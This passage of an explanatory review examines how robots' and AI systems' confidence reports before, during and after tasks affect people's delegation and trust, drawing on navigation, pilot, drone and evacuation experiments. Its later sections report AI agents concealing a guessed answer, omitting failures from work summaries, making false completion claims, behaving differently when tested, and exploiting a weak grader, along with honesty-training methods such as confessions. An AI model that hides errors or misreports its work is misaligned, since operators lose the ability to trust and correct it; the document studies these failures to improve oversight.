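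Conlon and colleagues suggest that average trust didn't increase because participants may have rated only the robot's driving and ignored how well it assessed itself. But there is also no reason to expect accurate reports to raise average trust. They should raise trust before tasks the robot can do and lower it before tasks it can't, and these changes may cancel out in a rating that covers four tasks. The result therefore doesn't count against the reports.

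### Control proportion

What participants did during each task is more informative. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the *control proportion*:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The measure is +1 when the robot makes every move in automatic mode and −1 when the participant makes every move. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, its value is (24 − 6) / 30, or +0.6.

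Participants left more of the driving to the robot when it reported "fair", "good" or "very good" confidence than when it reported "bad" or "very bad". With informed reports alone, delegation again differed clearly between the two lowest labels and the two highest. Some participants still used automatic mode after a poor report, which Conlon and colleagues think might be a bias towards automation. The bonus rules could also explain this, because manual moves lost points and participants could lose fewer by letting the robot cross ground they could see was clear.

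The control proportion counts moves regardless of where they happen. Suppose a route takes 30 moves, five of them between craters. A participant who steers through the craters and leaves the rest to the robot scores +0.67. She would get the same score by steering for five moves on open ground and leaving the craters to the robot. A difference in control proportion therefore shows that people responded to the report, but not that they took over in the right places.

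The random reports make this limitation more serious, because participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Participants who got a random "very good" were likely to let the robot drive, even with many craters ahead, which is misuse. A random "very bad" could lead them to spend bonus points on steering a robot that would have arrived safely by itself, which is disuse. With only four such tasks, they had little chance to discover that these reports were random.

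Comparing informed reports with random ones could also have shown why failures fell. Any message about the robot's confidence might remind people to watch for craters, so even a meaningless report might prevent some failures. Conlon and colleagues plotted the outcomes with random reports but left them out of the test, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the forecast itself.

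*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a companion study by the same team, also used an online navigation task. It found better performance, better-informed choices between manual and automatic control, and increased trust. Israelsen and colleagues note that it too compared informed reports with random ones. It supports the main result, but less strongly than an independent replication would, because the same team tested a similar task.

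The companion study examined reports of how well the robot would do relative to the operator's expectations. In the grid world, the robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move, and the researchers set the lowest acceptable total at 0. A robot that reliably took 80 moves would therefore report high confidence, even to an operator who needed it to arrive within 40.

### Approving or cancelling the whole task

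Some operators can't take over partway through a task and have to decide at the start whether to delegate it. Brett Israelsen tested this decision in his 2019 doctoral research, which he and colleagues later summarised. He recruited 255 people through Mechanical Turk to supervise the doughnut truck. They saw a map showing the truck, the motorcycle gang and the destination, and then authorised or cancelled the delivery. Depending on their group, they also saw an outcome assessment, a solver-quality report, both or neither. The reports gave their scores in words. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, with a heavy penalty for approving a delivery that ended in capture and a light one for cancelling.

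Supervisors who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than those in the other groups. This is better evidence of a benefit than the grid-world result, because cancelling more deliveries couldn't have raised the number completed. It makes sense that the two reports worked best together, since the quality of an outcome forecast depends on the plan behind it.

The choice of maps may have made the reports look more useful than they would be in everyday work. The team generated 500 road networks and discarded 159, including those where the truck started right next to its destination or the gang. In many of those cases, a supervisor could have guessed the result from the map alone. If most of a dispatcher's deliveries are that obvious, a report will change fewer of her decisions. But the team also discarded networks with too many roads for people to take in easily,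 where a report might have helped even more.

Trust was slightly higher in the group with both reports. Israelsen and colleagues read the small size of the increase as a sign that supervisors had reasonable expectations of a truck with a difficult job. It could equally mean that people paid little attention to the reports when they filled in the questionnaire.

### Delegating to AI systems

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested how people's beliefs about an AI system affect delegation. Participants could let the AI handle decisions about grammar, travel and questions about images. Those who thought the AI was more accurate were much more likely to delegate, although the link was weaker for images, where delegation was already common. People who generally trusted automation also tended to delegate more, but knowledge of AI didn't reliably predict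 delegation.

A forecast that changes what people believe should therefore change what they delegate, but the change may be too small. The participants adjusted their beliefs only about half as far as the evidence warranted. If people respond to forecasts the same way, a report that should raise an operator's estimate from 50% to 80% would raise it only to about 65%. The grid-world participants, by contrast, followed even random reports, perhaps because the dark map gave them so little other information.

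Operators can also misjudge themselves. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Suppose a system accurately reports a 70% chance of success and the operator believes it. If her own chance is 60% but she thinks it is 80%, she will keep the task even though the system is more likely to succeed. Improving the system's report would not correct this mistake, because she already believes an accurate report and her error is about her own ability.

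One remedy is to assign each task according to the system's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which letting AI agents pass tasks to people improved performance and satisfaction, whether or not the people knew the AI was doing this. This approach avoids the operator's overconfidence but makes the system's overconfidence more dangerous, because nobody looks at a case that the system wrongly rates as easy.

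When operators do choose whether to delegate, mistaken low forecasts are hard to discover. In *The Confidence Game*, the user must delegate a task to find out whether the agent would succeed. That user is a computer model that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but a human operator has the same problem. She will soon notice if a robot reports 85% and keeps failing. But if it reports 15% for buildings it could enter 85% of the time, she will keep it outside and never learn that the reports were wrong. She can check low forecasts by occasionally sending the robot in anyway when a failure would do little harm.

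### When the forecast goes out of date

A before-task report describes the task as it looked when the system made the forecast. Suppose a robot must complete ten stages in a row, with a 98% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all ten is about 82%, and it reports this before it sets off. After four stages a wheel is damaged, which lowers its chance on each remaining stage to 85%. Its chance of finishing is now about 38%, but an operator who relies on the original report still expects 82%.

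The report would be out of date even if nothing had gone wrong. With four stages done and six left at 98% each, the chance of finishing would have risen to about 89%. Underestimating the chance is usually less dangerous, but it could lead the operator to call back a robot that has already got past the hardest part.

According to *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a robot's abilities are hard to judge when it is worn or damaged, when its surroundings are uncertain, or when conditions differ from those in which engineers tested it. Any of these can change after the forecast, sometimes before the robot has started. The grid world was an easy test for before-task reports because the tasks were short and the craters didn't move. Conlon and colleagues warn that in longer or more complex tasks, a stale report could lead people to push a robot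 beyond its limits.

A reason can help the operator notice that a forecast no longer applies. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute writes in *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)* that good delegation requires each team member, among other things, to give a reason for accepting or refusing a task. If a robot reports an 82% chance of success *provided that the floor is dry*, an operator who sees water coming under the door knows that she needs a new estimate. Without that condition, she would have to work out for herself whether the water matters.

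## Does reporting confidence during the task help people step in at the right time?

A confidence report during the task can replace a forecast that has gone out of date. But the operator is usually busy when it arrives and may have only seconds to act. To be useful, the report must prompt her to take over before a failure, without taking too much of her attention or causing her to interrupt a system that is working well.

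### Pilots and ice

The best-known test of in-task reports took place in a flight simulator. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a decision aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half had a display of the aid's current confidence and its recent trend, updated during the flight.

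The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Reversing quickly matters because ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and the remedies are opposite. A pilot lowers the nose for a stalled wing and pulls back for a stalled tailplane. If the display shows low confidence, she has more reason to suspect the diagnosis when her first response fails. An overall reliability figure doesn't give her that reason, because it is the same in every encounter.

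However, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of giving pilots a figure for each encounter from the benefit of updating it as the encounter developed. A third group, given one fixed figure at the start of each encounter, would have shown how much the updates added. The pilots' greater readiness to reverse suggests that the updates helped, but a single low figure at the start might have had the same effect.

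An earlier icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, shows why pilots need some warning that an aid may be wrong. It compared three groups of nine pilots, one of which flew without an aid. Accurate information improved how pilots handled the ice, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. Their performance dropped especially sharply when the display gave commands instead of describing the aircraft's condition. A misleading confidence display could do similar damage, since a high figure beside a wrong diagnosis gives the pilot another reason to follow the diagnosis.

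Confidence information doesn't always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people managed uncrewed vehicles with advice from an automated system, and some of them also saw how confident the system was. Seeing this made no difference to the accuracy or speed of their decisions, their workload or their trust. The paper suggests that people may depend more on confidence information when they have a second task and less time to check the advice. That would fit the icing result, because a pilot on approach also has to fly the aircraft. But this is an after-the-fact explanation, and testing it would require an experiment that varied the second task.

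### A robot that misread its signs

The pilots in the icing study always had control of the aircraft, but an operator supervising a robot has to decide when to take control and when to hand it back. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied how live reports of a robot's confidence affect those decisions.

Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the task, in which a robot drove through a course of boxes with labels such as "turn right". The operator could read the labels through the robot's camera. The robot followed a fixed route with planned mistakes, but it appeared to read its directions from QR codes beside the labels, so the mistakes looked like misread codes. Operators could leave it in automatic mode or choose the direction themselves. They also had secondary tasks, and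 their pay depended on these as well as on speed, wrong turns and collisions.

Holly Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that 12 people did the task without feedback and 16 did it with a display of the robot's confidence. Those with feedback divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, but their trust was no different.

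That last result is weak evidence that feedback doesn't affect trust. A simple comparison of 12 people with 16 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.1 standard deviations. A summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that status feedback *can* improve trust, but again with more workload. As with before-task reports, though, a display can help people make better decisions without raising their average trust.

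The two groups also differed in age, averaging 37 without feedback and 22 with it, so some of the difference in switching or workload may have come from the participants rather than the display. More switching isn't necessarily worse, either. If the robot has one bad stretch in the middle of a run, an operator who handles it perfectly will switch twice, while one who never notices it won't switch at all.

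Yanco concludes that designers should give feedback only when the robot is failing. This is a reasonable way to reduce the workload, but the comparison did not test it, because no group received feedback only when the robot was failing.

The experiment's findings on early failures are a reason to keep some of the good news. Operators pressed buttons at intervals to show whether their trust had gone up or down, and by this measure early failures lowered trust more than later ones. Questionnaires after the run did not show this loss. In an earlier experiment in the series, they had shown the biggest drop for failures in the middle or at the end. People filling in a questionnaire tend to give extra weight to what happened last.

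Part of the difference comes from how the researchers added up trust over a run. They used the area under the trust curve, so a drop in the second minute of a twelve-minute run can lower the total for ten minutes, while the same drop in the tenth minute lowers it for two. But the operator does trust the robot less during those ten minutes. Desai and colleagues also found that trust has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in the robot's performance. An operator may therefore keep steering long after the robot has recovered from an early failure. A report that the robot's confidence is high again could persuade her to hand back control, but a system that reports only failures would never send one.

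### Reassessing after a surprise

A robot must detect a change in its chances of success before it can report one. It could simulate the rest of the task again at every step, but this takes a lot of computing and usually gives the same answer. In 2023, Conlon and colleagues developed a method called event-triggered generalized outcome assessment, which repeats the simulation only when the robot observes something its model didn't predict.

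The method has four steps:

1. **Predict.** Before setting off, the robot simulates the task many times. For each later moment, it stores the probabilities of what it expects to observe, such as the number of craters in view. It uses the same simulations to give the operator a before-task report.
2. **Observe.** At each moment of the real task, it compares what its sensors detect with the stored prediction for that moment.
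3. **Compute the surprise index.** This is the total probability of all the outcomes that were less likely than the one it observed. A low index means a surprising observation. If the robot monitors several quantities, it uses the lowest index among them.
4. **Reassess if the index is below 0.05.** The robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position, stores the new predictions and reports its new confidence. Otherwise it carries on.

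Suppose the robot's model gives the following probabilities for the number of craters in view:

| Craters seen | Predicted probability | Surprise index | Reassess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.30 | No |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 | No |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | Yes |

If the robot sees two craters, the only less likely outcome was three craters, so the index is 0.03 and the robot reassesses. It also reassesses when conditions are better than expected. If it expected three craters and finds none, its confidence will probably rise.

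A threshold of 0.05 can produce false triggers in more than 5% of checks. If the model in the table is exactly right, the robot will see two or three craters 10% of the time and reassess each time. The problem is worse when there are few possible outcomes. If the model gives 60% to no craters and 40% to one, seeing one has an index of 0 because no outcome is less likely, so the robot treats a common event as the greatest possible surprise. Adding the probability of the observed outcome to the sum would fix this. Two craters in the table would then have an index of 0.10 and three would have 0.03, so only three would trigger a reassessment. With this change, a correct model would produce false triggers in at most 5% of checks of any one quantity.

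A 5% rate would still mean an average of two unnecessary reassessments in a task with 40 checks. They take the robot only some computing time, but in the published method each one also sends the operator a report, even if the confidence has barely changed. She would get fewer interruptions if the system held back reports that couldn't affect her decision.

Conlon and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a robot had to deliver supplies to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Hitting enough craters would break the robot, and patches of dust made its movements less predictable. It had learned to drive on an empty map, so it had no training in avoiding obstacles. Its main protection was to choose a safer destination. It could see obstacles up to ten squares away, so unexpected ones could trigger a new assessment before it reached them.

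The team compared three ways of choosing the destination: at random, by a single assessment before setting off, or by that assessment plus event-triggered reassessments. The robot made 100 attempts with each method. When the obstacles stayed where the map showed them, both assessment methods led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between them. In another set of runs, the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot being informed, and the method with reassessments led to significantly more deliveries than either of the others.

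In a second test, the robot had only one destination, and obstacles appeared or disappeared at steps 10 and 30. Its reported confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

These results show that reassessing helps when the map goes out of date, but not that the surprise index is the best way to decide when to reassess. The team didn't test a robot that reassessed every ten steps, which might have done as well. The conditions were also favourable, because the robot's model matched how it moved in the simulation exactly and lacked only the obstacles it hadn't seen. If dust had affected the real robot more than its model allowed for, every new assessment would have repeated the error. The trigger also monitored only craters and dust, so a failing battery would not have set it off.

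The simulations also did not include an operator. The robot responded to its own reports by changing its destination at once, whereas a person has to notice the report, believe it and have a better option. Conlon and colleagues expected the method to improve operators' decisions and reduce their workload, and said their next step was a study with people.

### Prompts triggered by the operator's choices

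As well as responding to surprises in the environment, the system can also monitor the operator and interrupt her when she seems to be relying on it too much or too little. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this with 70 people and a simulated drone.

The method compares three probabilities: the system's chance of success, the operator's chance if she does the task by hand, and her estimate of the system's chance. The system can't observe her estimate, but it can infer something about it from her choices. If she lets the drone inspect a road, she presumably thinks the drone is better at it than she is. She is trusting the drone too much if it is actually worse, and too little if she inspects the road by hand when the drone would do better.

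Participants looked for potholes at 24 checkpoints and chose at each one whether to inspect the road image themselves or let the drone do it. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone's inspection was. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% of the time in a thunderstorm, which made the screen dark and blurred. In a separate test, people inspecting the images themselves were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in the storm, so the drone was the better choice only in good weather.

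The weather changed after every eight checkpoints. Half the groups had only the indicator. The others also got a prompt, "This choice might not be a good idea", when they made the worse choice and had also made it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The table gives the share of checkpoints that participants inspected by hand:

| Weather | Information | First eight | Second eight | Last eight |
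|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | Indicator only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Indicator and prompts | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | Indicator only | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Indicator and prompts | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The first row is the most worrying for designers of continuous displays. When the storm began, the indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable, but participants hardly changed what they did. The instructions had told them that manual inspection succeeded about 75% of the time on average, so they had most of the information they needed to make the better choice. With prompts, manual inspection rose from 19% to 50%.

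Okamura and Yamada note that earlier research had favoured constant displays. For example, they cite a 2013 study of automated driving by Helldin and colleagues as evidence that such displays help drivers maintain the right level of trust. To explain the difference, they suggest that a display may help people avoid misplaced trust but do less for those who already have it. Someone who keeps using the drone doesn't find out how well she would have done by hand, so she gets little new evidence unless something first makes her change her behaviour.

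The evidence for the prompts is weaker than it looks in the table. Okamura and Yamada tested whether each group changed over time, not whether the groups differed from each other. They found significant changes in the group with prompts where the group without prompts had none. In the first storm of the good-storm-good sequence, the gap between 50% and 28% is about twice its standard error, right at the edge of the usual 5% significance level. In the good weather of the other sequence, the gap between 22% and 32% is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance.

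The two kinds of mistake also had very different effects on the success rate. If participants were as good by hand as the people in the separate test, increasing manual inspection from 28% to 50% in the storm would raise their success rate from 58.1% to 64.5%. Reducing it from 32% to 22% in good weather would raise the rate only from 86.4% to 86.9%. Half a percentage point may not be worth interrupting the operator for. Okamura and Yamada suggest weighing the value of each outcome as well as its probability, which would let the system skip the prompt in such cases. It would also allow for operators who accept slightly worse results so they can do other work.

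To use this method elsewhere, the system needs a good estimate of how well the operator would do by hand. In the experiment, the researchers could get one from people doing the same inspections. A rescue robot is unlikely to have a good estimate of how well a particular operator steers through smoke, and if it overestimates her skill, it will advise her to take over when she shouldn't. The prompts also can't appear before her second mistake. That is acceptable when inspecting potholes, but in a rescue the first mistake could destroy the robot.

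### Continuous display or interruption

Okamura and Yamada's experiment is the closest of these studies to a direct comparison of continuous and event-triggered reports, but it added prompts to an indicator instead of replacing the indicator with prompts. The prompts also gave different information from the indicator, because they were based on an assessment of the participant's choice and not just the drone's reliability. Choosing between continuous and event-triggered reports therefore depends partly on reasoning about workload, false alarms and time.

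A continuous display takes up attention even when nothing important has changed. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes one for pilots whose aircraft flies itself in a dogfight. It includes the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The autonomy reassesses the situation several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Some pilots asked to see the indicator of who had the advantage only when their aircraft was on the defensive. These are early impressions without figures, but they agree with Yanco's advice to report mainly when something is wrong.

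If a system reports only when something is wrong, the operator will take its silence to mean that all is well, which is safe only if the system rarely misses trouble. Suppose a robot checks its situation regularly and is in trouble at 5% of the checks. Its alert goes off at 90% of the checks when it is in trouble and at 10% of the checks when it is not. After a silent check, the chance that the robot is in trouble is only about 0.6%, so the operator can safely attend to something else. After an alert, the chance is about 32%, so about two alerts in three are false, and the operator may start to ignore them.

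Research on alarms suggests that false alarms and misses cause different kinds of harm. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment with uncrewed aircraft in which people did worse on a monitoring task when there were more false alarms, and worse on a separate inspection task when there were more misses. A similar study with ground vehicles found that people who thought they were good at controlling their attention suffered more from false alarms, because they responded too little to alerts. Those who thought they were poor at it suffered more from misses, because they relied too much on the system.

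Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, note that operators often rely on alarm systems too little, so the person and the alarm together detect problems less well than the alarm would alone. The operator either trusts the alarm too little or overrates herself, as the fact-checkers did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

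Interrupting the operator is most justified when there is little time to act. Suppose a robot moves one square per second and detects a crater ten squares ahead, and its operator needs four seconds to take over. If the robot reports its confidence on a continuous display, she has to look at the display within six seconds. If she is doing other work and glances at it every 20 seconds, she will look in time only 30% of the time. With an audible alert, if the robot takes two seconds to reassess and she takes one to notice, she has seven seconds left to take over.

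Reducing false alarms takes some of that time. A robot that waits three seconds to confirm what it has seen leaves her only four, exactly what she needs. A display that averages the last few seconds to avoid flickering also delays the warning. Designers can accept such delays when the robot can stop and wait for a decision. The pilot of an aircraft on approach may have to tolerate more false alarms to get an earlier warning, because the aircraft can't stop and wait.

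A system can also combine the two, with a display the operator can check at any time and an alert for changes that could affect her decision. If she would call the robot back when its chance of success fell below 40%, a drop from 90% to 80% needs no alert, but a drop from 45% to 35% does. So does a rise from 35% to 45%, because otherwise she may leave the robot idle after its chance of success has recovered. Small movements around 40% could set off repeated alerts, so the system might wait until the figure reaches 45% before reporting that the robot can continue.

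## What is a report after the task good for?

An after-task report can help the operator decide whether to accept the result and how far to trust the system next time. It cannot prevent the failure it describes, but it can persuade her to use the system again afterward. A report that serves one of these purposes may fail at the others. For instance, a robot's apology may win back her trust without helping her judge whether the room it searched is empty.

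### Accepting the result

Frasca and colleagues built robot software that makes a basic check of whether finished work is correct. Each action has *post-conditions*, facts that should be true if the action succeeded. The software checks them after every step and records whether the step succeeded or failed, and why. It keeps this record after the task so the operator can ask what happened.

A report based on such a record can still be wrong. Suppose the post-condition for searching a room is that the camera has scanned the whole floor. The robot will report a completed search even if somebody is lying under a table. This is an *honest error*, meaning that the report agrees with the evidence the system had, but the evidence was incomplete.

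In *false reporting*, the report contradicts the system's own evidence or describes work the system didn't do. AI agents (language models that use tools such as code editors and web browsers) are especially prone to this. Their closing summaries are generated text, like the probabilities they state, and may not match the record of their actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released in July, describes two cases in which the model concealed a guess. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety tests.) In the first, a multiple-choice question required the model to subtract liabilities from assets. It calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, which wasn't one of the options. It then guessed that the answer key had about $3,600, gave that as its answer, and left out the liabilities total because that figure would have exposed the mismatch.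 In the second, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle from the puzzle's familiar look, then presented the guess as the result of an analysis.

Honest errors and false reporting both leave the operator with a wrong result, but they need different remedies. Better sensors or more thorough tests can reduce honest errors. Comparing the summary with the record can catch false reporting. If an agent claims its program passed every test, the record will show whether it ran the tests, though not whether they were good enough.

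An agent can also make an honest error by repeating another agent's false report. Before publishing the card, Anthropic asked another of its models to review a draft, and the review pointed to signs that Opus 5, when directing other agents, could pass on their claims without verifying them.

### How often agents claim work they haven't done

In May 2026, Anthropic published results from a test of how honestly its models summarise programming work. The testers gave each model a record of a coding session that hadn't fully succeeded, presented it as the model's own work, and asked for a summary. In some sessions the code failed its tests or lacked a feature the user had requested. In others the agent had made a design decision without approval. The request for a summary didn't ask about problems, and some versions of it began by praising the work.

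Claude Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic describes this as a five-fold drop, though 27.6% is about 7.5 times 3.7%.

These percentages apply only to sessions that contained failures. An operator who receives a summary that reports no failures needs to know how likely it is to have omitted one. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks and never reports a failure that didn't happen. About 0.9% of its clean summaries will omit a failure if its omission rate is 3.7%, and about 6.5% will if the rate is 27.6%. If the agent fails more often, these shares will rise even if its omission rate stays the same.

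Anthropic acknowledges that the test also has limits. The sessions were shorter than many in which the problem occurs in real use, and the model hadn't produced the work itself, so it may describe its own failures differently.

Anthropic's broader audit measures *false completion claims*, which it defines as claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. One AI model runs about 3,200 sessions that probe the behaviour of the model under test, and another scores the results. Opus 5 scored about as well as, or better than, three other recent Claude models on nearly all measures of misleading users. It improved greatly at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. An operator can't use them to estimate how many of her tasks will end with a false claim.

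Anthropic also monitored use of Opus 5 inside the company and found that fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses were at least as misleading about the underlying calculation as the $3,600 example. This is consistent with the 3.7% for the earlier model, because most responses don't follow a failure and Anthropic was looking for a narrower, more serious kind of false report. The monitoring can also miss cases. People who tried the model before its release complained that it made overconfident claims, some based on invented data, and later withdrew them with theatrical apologies.

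It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model has made an honest error, so Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some transcripts where the model invented facts, the descriptions indicated that it was representing them as fabrications. This suggests that some false reports aren't honest errors. However, Anthropic mainly examined an early version of Opus 5, and only transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the finding doesn't show how common such cases are.

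A perfect test score doesn't prove that a model's reports are reliable either. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 never reported false numbers in a test with planted errors in a data set or in the code that analysed it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, about its own tests, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently elsewhere.

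### Training a model to report its own shortcomings

A model can learn to hide failures if its training rewards work that looks successful. If it takes a shortcut that the grading program misses, it gets the full reward, and admitting the shortcut could only reduce that reward.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After its main answer, the model writes a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grading model rewards the confession only for honesty and completeness. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that took a shortcut keeps that reward and earns more by admitting it.

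In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it reported failing to follow this instruction.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of failures it didn't confess to must be higher, and depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of responses, and 44% if it broke them in only 10%.

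In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool, both for the main answers and for the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which got worse while appearing to improve. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had broken its instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false one. The result is encouraging because developers often have no reliable way to check whether a model followed its instructions, but it may not hold for models that are better at inventing false accounts.

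The experiment also shows why confessions can't replace better training of the main answer. The model became more honest about its shortcuts but kept taking them. The operator benefits only if somebody requests the confession, reads it and acts on it.

Confessions are also much better at catching false reporting than honest mistakes. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that adds up the wrong three months of invoices may sincerely report that it followed every instruction.

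OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that it used relatively little computing power and data. Training models to disclose may also make them disclose too much. Anthropic found that Opus 5's attempts to disclose its bad behaviour were sometimes over-dramatic or distracting, which could make an important admission harder to find.

### Learning how far to trust the system next time

To judge how reliable a system's stated confidence is, an operator needs to compare the confidence it reported earlier with the true outcome. The system's own account of the outcome isn't a safe substitute. Suppose a robot reports 80% confidence before each of 50 searches. It succeeds in 30, but wrongly reports success after 10 of the 20 failures. An operator who relies on its after-task reports will count 40 successes, which matches the 80% it predicted. The false reports make the robot's forecasts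 look perfectly calibrated when they are 20 percentage points too high.

She also needs a record of the figure she based her decision on. If the robot reported 80% before the task and 30% just before it failed, the lower figure may show that its reports during the task are useful, but it should not count in favour of the 80% forecast she relied on when she sent the robot in.

The cause of a failure affects what she should learn from it. If the robot failed because of a wheel that an engineer has since replaced, she can infer little from the failure about the next attempt. If it failed because it couldn't recognise a glass door, she should expect trouble in any building with glass doors.

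A system's reliability can also change, which makes older results misleading. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 searches, damages its camera, and then succeeds in 2 of 5. Its overall success rate is still 80%, but its rate since the damage is 40%. Five searches are too few for a precise estimate, but the robot did the first 20 with a working camera, so they may not show how reliable it is now.

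*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), a study in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, examines how feedback affects people's trust in automation whose reliability changes, and their confidence in themselves. Both affect whether people rely on the automation. A report after the task therefore needs to show an operator how her own attempts turned out as well as how the automation performed, because feedback on the automation alone won't correct her if she overrates herself.

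### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, the operator may stop using a system even if it is still her best option. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested whether a robot could regain people's trust with a short message, and whether the timing mattered.

Participants recruited online followed a simulated robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. The robot took either a direct route or a roundabout one through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit, follow a sign to a marked exit about as far away, or go back the way they came.

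After a roundabout trip, some participants saw an apology or a promise in a speech bubble as soon as they reached the meeting room. Others saw a message during the emergency, as they chose an exit. The researchers analysed 319 people, after excluding the 29% who couldn't correctly identify the robot's message afterwards. The paper's group sizes, p-values and total of 170 followers imply the percentages for the groups that saw a speech bubble:

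| Route | Message | When it appeared | People | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | – | 56 | 71% |
| Roundabout | None | – | 58 | 24% |
| Roundabout | Promise to do better "next time" | After the trip | 25 | 40% |
| Roundabout | Apology | After the trip | 34 | 41% |
| Roundabout | Empty speech bubble | In the emergency | 38 | 39% |
| Roundabout | Promise to do better "this time" | In the emergency | 33 | 79% |
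| Roundabout | Apology | In the emergency | 34 | 62% |
| Roundabout | "This exit is closer." | In the emergency | 41 | 73% |

All three messages given during the emergency brought back significantly more people than no message did. Neither early message did so, and both had about the same result as an empty speech bubble. The evidence that timing matters is much stronger for the promise than for the apology. The late promise did significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), while the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

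The wording of the promise changed along with its timing. Robinette and colleagues suggest that participants may have found "next time" less reliable because there might never be a next time, whereas "this time" applied to a decision they were already facing.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the comparison with a similar simulation. Only 23% of people followed the robot after an early message, compared with 70% after a late one. This supports the original result well, but it isn't an independent replication because Wagner worked on both studies. The researchers excluded 234 of their 558 participants for failing to identify the message. Real operators who pay little attention would probably respond less to the messages.

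The follow-up also tested possible explanations. Showing the late message for only three seconds reduced the share who followed the robot from 70% to 53%. Nayyar and Wagner take this as evidence that people need time to absorb the message, but with groups of about 30, the drop could be due to chance. Removing the emergency and its countdown had a clearer effect. The early and late groups then followed the robot 42% and 50% of the time, which is not a significant difference. The advantage of a late message may therefore depend on people having to decide quickly under threat.

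Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address its mistake until someone next has to decide whether to trust it. That is poor advice if the operator might accept a bad result in the meantime. A robot that has missed part of a building should report this immediately, then mention it again when the operator is deciding whether to send it into another building. Neither experiment included a group that received both messages.

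A message can also get people to follow a robot again without calibrating their trust. The promise gave participants no evidence that the robot had improved. The message "This exit is closer" was inaccurate, because the marked exit was about as close, yet 73% followed the robot. If its guidance had still been bad, the same messages would have led people to misuse the robot.

Some attempts to repair trust also give the operator false information about what happened. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment in which 164 people worked with a robot that sometimes picked the wrong box. After a mistake, the robot apologised, explained what had gone wrong, promised to do better, or denied the mistake. An operator who believed the denial would count a failure as a success and expect too much of the robot next time.

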